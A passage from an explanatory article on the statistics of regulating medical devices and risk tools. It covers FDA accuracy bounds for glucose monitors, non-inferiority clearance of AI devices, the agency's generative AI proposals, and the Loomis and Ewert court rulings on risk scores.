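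The regulation does not specify a formula for the bound, so a monitor near the threshold could pass or fail on the same data depending on the method used. With 178 accurate readings out of 200, the exact method puts the bound just under the 85 percent threshold, while a common textbook approximation puts it at 85.4 percent.

### Many readings, few people

The choice of formula matters much less than the assumption that readings are independent, which is false for glucose monitors. In the Dexcom G6 studies, 159 adults supplied 19,329 pairs of readings and laboratory values, about 120 per person, during clinic sessions of up to 12 hours. If a sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high at noon, it will probably still read too high at 12:15, so the second reading adds little information.

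Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if readings from one person are no more alike than readings from different people, and 1 if they are all right or all wrong together. With $m$ readings from each person, $n$ readings carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 200 readings came from 20 people with 10 readings each, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The effective number is then about 71, and the pass mark rises from 179 accurate readings to roughly 184. If $\rho$ were 1, the study would really contain only 20 observations, and all 20 people would need accurate readings for the monitor to pass.

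One remedy is the bootstrap. The analyst draws people at random from the study, with replacement, keeps all the readings of each person drawn, and recalculates the share. After thousands of repeats, the lower bound is the value that 95 percent of the results exceed. *Performance of the Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System in Pregnant Women* reports one-sided bounds from a bootstrap with 5,000 repeats. Ameur (2026), in *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation*, says that many published studies report only point estimates, and recommends confidence intervals and, for tracking accuracy over time, models that account for repeated measurements.

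The FDA's decision summary for the G6, which Innolitics reproduces, shows how much clustering can matter. Of 1,920 adult readings below 70 mg/dL, 88.5 percent were within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value. The lower confidence bound was 85.4 percent, 0.4 of a percentage point above the required 85 percent. If the readings had been independent, the bound would have been about 87.3 percent. The published bound is what roughly 290 independent readings would give, so Dexcom's analysis evidently allowed for clustering.

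The Eversense 365, an implanted sensor made by Senseonics, has its own closely related regulation. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for this monitor lists 3,040 readings below 70 mg/dL from a study of 110 adults. Of these, 87.2 percent were accurate, with a lower confidence bound of 86.3 percent. That is almost exactly the bound for 3,040 independent readings, and the other bounds in the table follow the same pattern. The document gives no method for calculating them. If the readings clustered as strongly as the G6's, the bound would be about 84.6 percent, below the 85 percent threshold in section 862.1355. The Eversense readings may well have clustered less, since Senseonics collected them at visits spread over a year. But the G6's bound is lower even though its point estimate is higher, most likely because the two companies calculated their bounds differently.

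Clustered errors are also a medical problem for people with automated insulin pumps. Scattered errors would partly cancel out, because the pump would give slightly too much at one moment and slightly too little at the next. A sensor that stays wrong for hours keeps pushing the dose in the same direction.

### The Dexcom G7 against the table

The FDA cleared the Dexcom G7, the G6's successor, under section 862.1355 in December 2022. Innolitics' *Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* contains the FDA's decision summary, which covers 308 adults and 39,193 pairs of values. The table compares the G7's results with the G6's bounds.

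| Monitor reads (mg/dL) | Within | Threshold | G7 share | G7 bound | G6 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | 85% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| 70 to 180 | 15% | 70% | 85.4% | 83.8% | 71.4% |
| Above 180 | 15% | 80% | 92.2% | 91.1% | 82.8% |
| Below 70 | 40 mg/dL | 98% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| 70 to 180 | 40% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Above 180 | 40% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
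| Any value | 20% | 87% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 88.2% |

On these figures the G7 meets all seven thresholds, most of them comfortably. However, the decision summary also contains a second breakdown of the same 18,379 readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which puts only 99.0 percent within 40 percent of the laboratory value, compared with 99.5 percent in the first. The lower confidence bound must exceed 99 percent, and a bound calculated from 99.0 percent could not, so the monitor would miss that requirement. The FDA does not explain the difference. Perhaps the first set of figures comes from a model that allows for clustering or gives each person equal weight, while the second pools the readings. Either approach is defensible, but the regulation refers only to "the percentage of iCGM measurements", which seems closer to pooling.

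The limits on false trends raise a similar question. Blood glucose was falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute in 642 of the adult pairs, and in 6 of these (0.9 percent) the G7 showed a rise of more than 1 mg/dL a minute. Those 6 are 0.1 percent of all the readings that showed such a rise. The regulation's wording allows either denominator, and the G7 passes with both. But this requirement has no confidence bound. With the smaller denominator, the upper bound would be about 1.8 percent even if the pairs were independent, so the G7 would fail if the requirement were written like the other seven.

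### What the fixed number gains

The clearest gain is that a company that wants to sell an integrated monitor now knows the accuracy targets before it starts its study, and can work out how many participants it needs. AJMC's *FDA Approves Dexcom G6, Streamlines Review for Similar Interoperable CGMs* reported that earlier monitors went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Torimoto and Okada note that Europe has historically had no accuracy standard specific to these monitors.

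The FDA's order gives no reason for choosing these particular targets, but each is between 0.1 and 2.8 percentage points below what the first monitor, the G6, had achieved. This suggests that the agency based them largely on the G6's performance and only partly, if at all, on how much error a pump can tolerate.

The bound also partly serves as a minimum sample size, which regulators have never set for these devices. *Clinical Performance Evaluation of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* (Freckmann, Eichenlaub and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 129 accuracy studies, which had between 6 and 318 participants, with a median of 30. Only about 15 percent of the articles justified their sample size. Under the FDA's rule, a company with a small study needs a much better result to pass, at least if it calculates the bound properly. Companies can also combine data from related products. According to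 Innolitics, Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 met the requirements with results pooled from the Libre 2, after a smaller study had shown that the two performed comparably.

The standard helps buyers compare monitors less than they might hope. Klonoff, Gabbay and colleagues (2024), in *Importance of FDA-Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitors to Ensure Accuracy*, call it the strictest of any regulator in the world. A buyer can reasonably treat it as a minimum, but it is a poor basis for ranking monitors. Freckmann and colleagues argue that one product can have as many levels of accuracy as it has studies, and that a fair comparison requires testing products together or under a standard protocol.

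### What it leaves open

The regulation requires a study that will "fully represent" the monitor's performance in its intended users, but leaves the design to the company and the FDA. Torimoto and Okada warn that a study limited to people with fairly stable glucose may overestimate accuracy. *Comparator Data Characteristics and Testing Procedures for the Clinical Performance Evaluation* proposes a partial remedy, which is to require at least 7.5 percent of the laboratory values to be below 70 mg/dL and at least 7.5 percent to be above 300.

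The thresholds apply only to adults. For children, the company must show "similar accuracy" or justify having no data, and the FDA judges whether that is acceptable. In the G6 studies, 76.1 percent of children's readings below 70 mg/dL were accurate, with a lower confidence bound of 67.5 percent, far below the adult threshold. Below 54 mg/dL, only 44 of 90 were accurate. The FDA still authorised the monitor from the age of two. In the monitor's favour, children's results at higher glucose levels were as good as adults' or better. The readings below 54 were also too low by an average of 20 mg/dL, which is safer than too high because it would make a pump give less insulin.

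The first requirement largely excludes missed lows because it groups readings by the value the monitor displays. If a person's glucose is 50 mg/dL and the monitor shows 85, the error counts in the 70 to 180 group, among thousands of ordinary readings. The requirement therefore resembles a predictive value more than a sensitivity. With its alert set at 55 mg/dL, the G7 missed 24 percent of the 1,037 occasions when an adult's blood glucose was that low. The regulation requires the label to describe missed alerts but doesn't limit them.

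The ban on the largest errors favours small studies. Suppose blood glucose is above 180 for one in every 2,000 of a monitor's readings below 70. If the readings are independent, a study with 200 readings below 70 has a 90 percent chance of containing none of these errors, while a study with 4,869, the number in the G7 study, has about a 9 percent chance. A bound on the error rate would have favoured the larger study.

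After a monitor goes on sale, the company must have manufacturing and product-release controls to ensure that its sensors still meet the specifications. The category's special requirements don't include a new accuracy study in people who use the monitor at home.

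## Most AI devices: clearance by comparison, and the 2026 debate on generative AI

Makers of most AI devices use premarket notification, known as the 510(k) route after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They ask the FDA to find the new product "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and if the agency agrees, it "clears" the product. IDx-DR was the first product of its kind, and the rules for integrated glucose monitors set pass marks, but neither is true of most AI devices.

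Section 513(i) of the Act sets the test, and the FDA's reviewers work through it as a series of questions:

1. Is the older product, known as the predicate, legally on the market?
2. Do the two products have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, they are equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, does it raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?
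5. If it doesn't, do the company's data show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate?

A "no" to either of the first two questions, or a "yes" to the fourth, rules out clearance, and the company has to find another predicate or route. Under FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if the two have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

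Statistics mostly come in at the fifth question, where they support a comparison. A reviewer can use a confidence interval for the difference between the two products to judge how much worse the new one might be, but not whether the old one was good enough. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker lead cleared in 1982, the US Supreme Court quoted a lower court's description of the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". That slightly overstates the point for later products, because in 1990 Congress added the words "as safe and effective" to the test. But clearance is still a relative finding, and FDA regulations treat it as misleading for a company to present it as official approval.

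### How much worse is still equivalent?

No study of finite size can show that two products perform exactly alike. A company can show instead that the new product is not worse by more than a stated amount, the non-inferiority margin $\delta$. For sensitivity, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} \le -\delta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} > -\delta.$$

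The new product passes if the lower confidence limit for the difference is above $-\delta$.

Suppose two programs read the same scans. Of every 100 patients with the disease, the old program finds 90 and the new one 88. They disagree on 12 patients, 7 found only by the old program and 5 only by the new one. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers found by only one program among $n$ diseased patients, the standard error of the difference is

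$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The table shows how the verdict changes with the size of the study, for a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Patients with the disease | 95% interval for the difference (points) | Ordinary significance test | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8.8 to +4.8 | No difference found | No |
| 400 | −5.4 to +1.4 | No difference found | No |
| 1,000 | −4.1 to +0.1 | No difference found | Yes |
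| 4,000 | −3.1 to −0.9 | New program worse | Yes |

With 100 patients, a company could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" even though the new program might be almost nine points worse. With 4,000 patients, the new program is demonstrably worse but still passes, because the shortfall is clearly smaller than the margin. The study with 400 patients fails on the lower end of a 95 percent interval but would pass on a one-sided 95 percent bound of −4.8, the kind of bound used for glucose monitors.

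Choosing the margin is a medical judgement, since a margin of 5 points tolerates up to 50 extra missed cases for every thousand people with the disease. The margin also strongly affects the cost of the study, because a narrower margin requires more patients. If the two programs are in fact equally good and disagree on 12 percent of diseased patients, a study with an 80 percent chance of success needs about 95 diseased patients for a 10-point margin, 380 for a 5-point margin and 2,350 for a 2-point margin. A company therefore has a strong incentive to argue for a wide margin.

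When the predicate is a competitor's software, a company often can't run it on its own images, so it compares its results with the predicate's published figures. Those figures are estimates, which adds a source of error that is easy to forget. IDx-DR's true sensitivity, for example, could be several percentage points above or below the published figure.

### A chain of small losses

A cleared product can serve as the predicate for the next one. Suppose each new program is truly 3 points less sensitive than the one before, and each company runs a good study with 2,000 diseased patients and a 5-point margin. Each program then has a nearly three-in-four chance of passing. After five generations, sensitivity would have fallen from 90 to 75 percent. The chance that all five programs would pass at the first attempt is about one in five. None of these clearances would be a statistical mistake, because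 each program is within the margin of its predecessor. Drug researchers worry about the same thing in chains of non-inferiority trials and call it "biocreep".

For AI devices, this decline is hypothetical. Newer software usually has better training data and methods, and companies compete on accuracy. But a comparison with the latest predicate would not reveal a decline. Regulators could detect one by comparing every new product with the original device or by setting a fixed minimum, such as the lower bounds that integrated glucose monitors must meet regardless of how their predicate performed.

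### What the FDA's 2025 draft guidance asks for

The January 2025 draft guidance covers what companies should include in an application for an AI device. It is not binding, and even in the final version "should" would mean a recommendation. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October that the FDA had made finishing the guidance a priority for the following twelve months. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the agency had received 46 comments on the draft. The two main device industry associations asked the FDA to match it more closely to the agency's other AI guidance.

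The FDA's statistical advice is similar to the design of the IDx-DR trial. Before a study starts, the company should write down its hypotheses, the result that counts as success on each main measure, a clinical reason for that choice, and a justification for the number of patients. The FDA also wants companies to keep the test data from the model's developers, to prevent "opportunistic tweaking", and to describe any difference between the version tested and the version sold. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

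Outsiders can't easily verify this kind of advance planning unless the company registers its study. In a 2026 review of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, only 34, or 2.5 percent, were linked to registered prospective trials. The other 1,323 may still have been tested, since stored scans can be a good test of software that reads scans, and a study can follow a strict plan that never appears in a public registry. Without registration, though, readers have to trust that the company ran only one analysis.

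Companies should also control the overall type I error rate when they test several things at once. If a company tests five independent measures at the 2.5 percent level and declares success if any one passes, a device that is inadequate on all five has about a 12 percent chance of passing. Testing each measure at 0.5 percent lowers that chance to just under 2.5 percent. IDx-DR needed no correction because it had to pass on both sensitivity and specificity.

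If a company makes a specific claim about its device's performance in one group, such as women or patients over 75, the FDA says the result for that group should be statistically significant and the study should include enough of those patients to show it. Without such a claim, the company needs only "reasonable numbers" from each group, so that the results have some meaning.

The FDA doesn't ask for proof in every group because that would require much larger studies. To show that sensitivity exceeds 80 percent when it is really 88, a study needs about 175 people with the disease for an 80 percent chance of success. Showing this separately in six groups that don't overlap would take over a thousand. A study might instead include 30 people with the disease from one group, and the device might detect it in 26 of them. That is 87 percent, close to the overall figure, but with a 95 percent interval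 from 69 to 96 percent. A hospital that mainly serves that group would have very little evidence about how the device performs on its own patients, even though the device is cleared and its overall result is strong.

A study's measure should also depend on who makes the decision. The software's own accuracy matters most when it works alone. If it helps a radiologist, the FDA expects a reader study, in which radiologists read images with and without it. Such a study measures how well the doctor and the software perform together, so a hospital can't use the result to justify removing the doctor.

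### Evidence for versions that don't exist yet

A company normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it every few months. To avoid repeated applications, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, changes that follow the plan need no new application. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

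Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recalls describing these plans to the FDA as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". This is a fair summary of the statistics, because the original confidence interval applies only to the version that produced the data. For later versions, the FDA has approved a decision rule, much like Neyman's rules of conduct, and the quality of that rule limits how much assurance there can be about those versions.

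A rule that is sound for one test can weaken with repeated use. If ten updates in a row were just bad enough to be unacceptable, and each took a fresh test with a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 22 percent. If the same test images are reused, developers learn which adjustments raise the score on those images. And if the plan compares each version only with the previous one, small losses can add up within a single product. A plan that compares every version with the original and refreshes the test data avoids most of these problems.

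In one case, Congress did prevent a decline in a device's performance after clearance from lowering the standard for the next product. When a company uses a device with a change control plan as a predicate, the law allows comparison only with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not with versions changed later under the plan.

### Why software standards assume failure

Long before AI, device engineers treated software risk differently from hardware risk. Risk usually combines the severity of a harm with its probability, and for hardware, tests can provide the probability. Identical pumps wear out at different times, so running 500 of them for a year helps engineers estimate how likely the next one is to fail. But identical copies of a program contain the same faults. If a line of code mishandles leap years, all 500 copies will fail on 29 February, and running more copies provides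 no further information.

Under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, developers must assume a software failure probability of 100 percent when they assign a program to one of three safety classes, because traditional statistical methods can't determine the probability of a systematic fault. The class then depends on how much harm a failure could cause, allowing for safeguards outside the software. The FDA gave the same advice for the same reason in its 2005 software guidance. Under the 2023 guidance that replaced it, the amount of documentation depends on whether a failure could lead to death or serious injury before any risk controls are in place.

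The assumption that software will certainly fail is compatible with the IDx-DR trial, which estimated how often a program is wrong. The assumption is a planning rule that determines how carefully a company must build and document its software, rather than a forecast. An error rate describes performance across patients. Even a program that always gives the same answer to the same image has a meaningful error rate if the test images are a random sample of those it will be used on, because the randomness comes from which patients are sampled.

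The two approaches still leave a gap for faults that appear only with one camera model or one rare combination of settings. A clinical study may never include those conditions, so a sensitivity of 87 percent is little evidence about such faults. The engineering standard addresses these faults, which no confidence interval covers, through careful development.

### A professional exam for software

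Generative AI makes both approaches harder to apply. These systems produce text, images or other content, and many accept almost any question. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, sets out ways to evaluate them. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. FDA expressly left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes.

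Few generative AI devices have reached the market. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on sale used generative AI "in a regulated way". Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, which uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and was cleared by the FDA through the 510(k) route in December 2025. The disagreement may be mostly about definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol.

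The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative AI, based on how doctors are assessed. Doctors sit exams, work under supervision and face periodic checks, but nobody tests them on every case they might meet. In the first stage, the company would run large numbers of non-clinical tests on the finished product. These would cover ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within its intended role, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when someone rephrases a question. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure, as would sending too few people.

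The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. The company could run the product on past patients' data, or in "shadow" mode, where it works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. It could also use actors trained to play patients, ask clinicians to judge how the product handles real cases, or run a prospective study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the choice would depend on the product's risk. The FDA judges that risk by how independently the product acts and how serious a wrong answer would be.

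Not all business groups like the analogy with doctors. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for tests of the specific tasks a product will perform, and objects to broad claims of "competency" that imply human-like ability. Whatever its commercial interests, the Chamber has a good statistical reason for this position. An exam works for doctors partly because people who can answer hard questions can nearly always do the easier things the exam leaves out. Software may pass the same exam and then fail at something no doctor would get wrong. Innolitics sees an advantage in shared exams because reviewers could compare scores across products. But the FDA lists problems with public test sets, including that the answers may have been in a model's training data.

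### How many conversations are enough?

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a critique on a law firm's blog, Lenz (2026) calls sample size the main challenge in clinical confirmation. The FDA concedes that some of the study designs "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints" and asks how companies should choose the number of cases.

The arithmetic from the X-ray example still works if someone first defines a serious error, decides what counts as one case, and draws the cases at random from the conversations the product will have in use. By the rule of three, 3,000 conversations without a serious error would then support a limit of one in 1,000 on the rate of serious errors. Ten thousand exam questions might not support any limit, because patients' messages aren't written like exam questions. Ten replies in one conversation also don't count as ten independent cases, for the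 same reason that ten glucose readings from one sensor don't.

There may also be no single right answer to compare with. The FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with the very different standard of "a median clinician in practice". A product that matched the median clinician would be worse than half of them, and with a non-inferiority margin it could be even worse. It might still be a great improvement for someone with no access to a doctor. Lenz raises an earlier difficulty, that the FDA doesn't discuss how a company should derive its acceptance criteria when the product's outputs vary and its behaviour may keep changing.

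Paying doctors to read thousands of conversations is expensive, so Innolitics proposes having another language model do most of the grading while people check a sample. The FDA appears open to this if the grader is independent of both the company and the model's developer. The weak point is the check on the grader. If doctors find 10 serious errors in 1,000 conversations and the AI grader caught all 10, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on its catch rate is $0.05^{1/10}$, or only about 74 percent. At that catch rate, 3,000 conversations that the grader passed as clean would support an upper limit on the serious error rate of about one in 740, not one in 1,000.

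Overall agreement is a much worse check. Innolitics earlier suggested that engineers and radiologists audit an AI grader against acceptance rates above 95 percent. If 1 percent of outputs contain a serious error, a grader that approved everything would agree with the auditors 99 percent of the time.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The most important question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring once it is on sale. To monitor a product, companies might rerun the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the docket drew more than 500 comments with competing views.

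Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, has argued since 2024 for relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study covers one version and one group of patients, months before launch, and that the company must pay for it before the product earns anything. Monitoring covers the real users and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. It also suits products built on another company's model, because the supplier may change the model without involving the device maker. Innolitics has suggested rerunning a performance test every night to catch such changes.

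These are strong arguments for monitoring, but weaker ones for less testing before launch. Suppose the FDA would tolerate one serious error in 1,000 conversations, and a product actually makes one in 200. A premarket study of 300 conversations has a 22 percent chance of finding no serious errors. After launch, clinicians review a random 1 percent of the first 100,000 conversations and find about five serious errors, when they would expect one at the tolerated rate. The monitoring has worked well, but about 500 users have already received a serious error, some 400 more than the limit allows. Running the product in shadow mode on 3,000 conversations would probably have revealed about 15 errors without harming anyone, though the company would have had to pay for it before launch.

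"Greater uncertainty" could also mean either of two concessions. In the X-ray example, a regulator could accept 80 percent confidence, instead of 95, that the failure rate is below 5 percent. That would take 32 clean tests instead of 59, but it would let in more products that break the limit. Or the regulator could keep 95 percent confidence and raise the limit to 10 percent, which would take 29 clean tests but treat a higher failure rate as acceptable. Companies save about the same amount of testing either way, so a rule that permits greater uncertainty should specify which concession it allows.

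Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies held responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Device makers have resisted some monitoring duties. MedTech Dive reported that the trade association AdvaMed, in comments on an earlier FDA consultation, warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements could harm safety and innovation, and argued that existing quality rules already cover surveillance after sale.

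Those existing rules may not be enough to support the trade. Under the 2025 draft guidance, the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) application unless the rules for that type of device call for one. Lenz notes that current quality rules require new verification when a company changes its design, but a generative product's performance can drift without any deliberate change, and thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. The FDA has offered such a trade before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks for other devices, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to follow through. Covington warned in August that formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away. By October, Taylor reported, the agency had listed a first draft among its priorities for the coming year.

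## Criminal risk scores: State v. Loomis and Ewert v. Canada

The device statistics in the last three sections described performance across many patients, but a judge passing sentence or a prison official deciding whether to recommend parole has to consider one person. Many judges and officials consult a risk assessment tool, which estimates how often people with certain characteristics reoffend. The highest courts of Wisconsin and Canada have both ruled on such tools, and neither required a confidence interval.

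### From answers to a rate

With an actuarial tool, an assessor answers a fixed list of questions about the offender, and each answer earns points toward a total score. The tool's developers have already scored a group of past offenders and followed them for some years. The new offender's estimated risk of reoffending is the share of people with similar scores in that group who reoffended.

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) has 12 items and nine risk categories. Its developers followed 618 patients released from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. Of the 116 people in the fifth category, 35 percent committed another violent act, so a new offender who scores in that category gets an estimated risk of 35 percent.

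A risk estimate depends on which offenses the developers counted and how long they tracked people. Slobogin (2026) points out in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* that many tools count any crime, or treat simple assaults as violence, when the legal standard concerns something more serious. Many also use rates measured over several years, which are a poor guide to what someone might do in a few months awaiting trial.

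COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, uses a defendant's criminal record and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Each score ranks the defendant within a comparison group. A score of 8 is fairly high, but the same rank could correspond to a reoffending rate of 20 percent in one place and 60 percent in another. To turn the rank into a rate, someone has to follow local defendants with that score and count how many reoffend.

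### Loomis: a score with written warnings

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. In the same report, the corrections department warned that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison.

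The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's highest court upheld the sentence without dissent.

Loomis had argued that the assessment violated his right to due process in three ways. First, defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis said he couldn't check the score because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. The court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge, and that he could verify its 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. This lets a defendant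 correct the inputs, but not check whether the formula gives them the right weight.

Loomis also claimed a right to an individualised sentence, and said using COMPAS meant judging him by what other people did. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score alone would raise due process problems. Northpointe's own user guide describes risk assessment as "about predicting group behavior". According to the corrections department, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even without a violent offence. But the court thought group data could still help a judge who weighed it with everything else.

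Loomis's last argument was that COMPAS takes gender into account. The parties couldn't agree on how, because its method was a trade secret. The court accepted that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on gender.

The court set three limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the scores may not be the determining factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and also warn that:

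- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, "not a particular high-risk individual";
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the comparison group is national, nobody has yet validated the tool in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
- Northpointe designed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

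The second warning contradicts the trial judge's statement to Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high-risk individual. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin still found no violation, because the judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

### What the number meant, and what the court left out

The warnings contain no numbers, and the court did not require a reoffending rate for each score, an interval around that rate, an error rate, a local validation study or disclosure of the formula. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, which federal courts and most states use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for trial. The court did not address the argument, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

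The judges reviewed the research on COMPAS. A New York study had found the tool satisfactory, but a 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 California study gave the general scale a value of 0.70, which the court called "the conventional standard", but the violence scale fell below that. The court said it could not judge the science.

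It also didn't explain what 0.70 measures. The figure is almost certainly the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in a separate opinion, described New York's result as "71% accuracy". If that figure is also an AUC, it doesn't mean that the tool was right about 71 people in 100. In a 2018 experiment that Slobogin describes, COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, and volunteers who saw only a few facts about each defendant were right about 62 percent of the time. The volunteers were told after each guess whether they had been right, but judges rarely get such feedback. In a later study without it, volunteers did much worse than an actuarial tool.

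The AUC depends only on how a tool ranks people, so it would stay the same even if every reoffending rate attached to the scores were double the true rate. In *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, researchers tested the VRAG on about 200 offenders and found an AUC of 0.72, which they considered good. But the reoffending rates in its categories differed from those in the original sample by an average of 21 percentage points, and most were lower. A court that sees only the AUC can't detect this error.

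Risk scores can be reported more informatively. Slobogin describes a pretrial tool that sorts defendants into six groups, with reoffending rates from about 5 to about 30 percent and a confidence interval for each. A judge who saw those figures would know that most people in even the highest-risk group did not reoffend, which the label "high risk" does not convey.

The trial judge also said that the score had "reinforced" his own assessment. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered in Loomis's case, so the score provided little independent support for his assessment.

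Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result and wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. The distinction is hard to apply. A judge who changes a sentence because of the score is probably relying on it, and otherwise the score adds nothing. The court's list of permitted uses has a similar problem. A judge may use a low score to keep someone out of prison but may not use a high score to send someone there. If two defendants are bound for prison and differ only in their scores, the judge could then imprison only the one with the higher score.

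### Equally calibrated, unequally wrong

The warning about minority offenders followed an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as higher risk than white defendants, and more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis and argued that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

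Both can be right. A tool is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. The table shows a hypothetical tool that is perfectly calibrated for two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffended, among those rated high | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffended, among those rated low | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
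| Rated high, among those who did not reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

A high rating carries the same risk in both groups. Yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is three times as likely to get a high rating as a similar person in group B. The difference comes from the overall reoffending rates, 40 percent in group A and 28 percent in group B. In the notation used for IDx-DR, with $\pi$ now the share who reoffend, the false positive rate is

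$$FPR = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot Se.$$

If the base rate $\pi$ differs between two groups and the tool makes mistakes, the predictive value, false positive rate and sensitivity can't all be equal across the groups. Someone has to choose which to equalise, and the Wisconsin court did not choose. Equal calibration may conceal a bias in the records. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a tool can predict arrests equally well in both groups and still overstate how often members of the more readily arrested group offend.

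### Ewert: a duty to find out

Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In 2000 he began to complain that the Correctional Service of Canada was assessing him with tools whose developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. He later challenged five of them, including the VRAG and a checklist for psychopathy. Officials had considered results from some of these tools when they set his security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

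Canadian law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this duty covers only record-keeping, and that a risk score can't be accurate or inaccurate but can only predict poorly, moderately well or strongly. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected both arguments by seven votes to two. It held that a risk score is information about an offender, and that the service must take reasonable steps to use scores that predict strongly. The two dissenters thought the duty only required officials to record the scores correctly.

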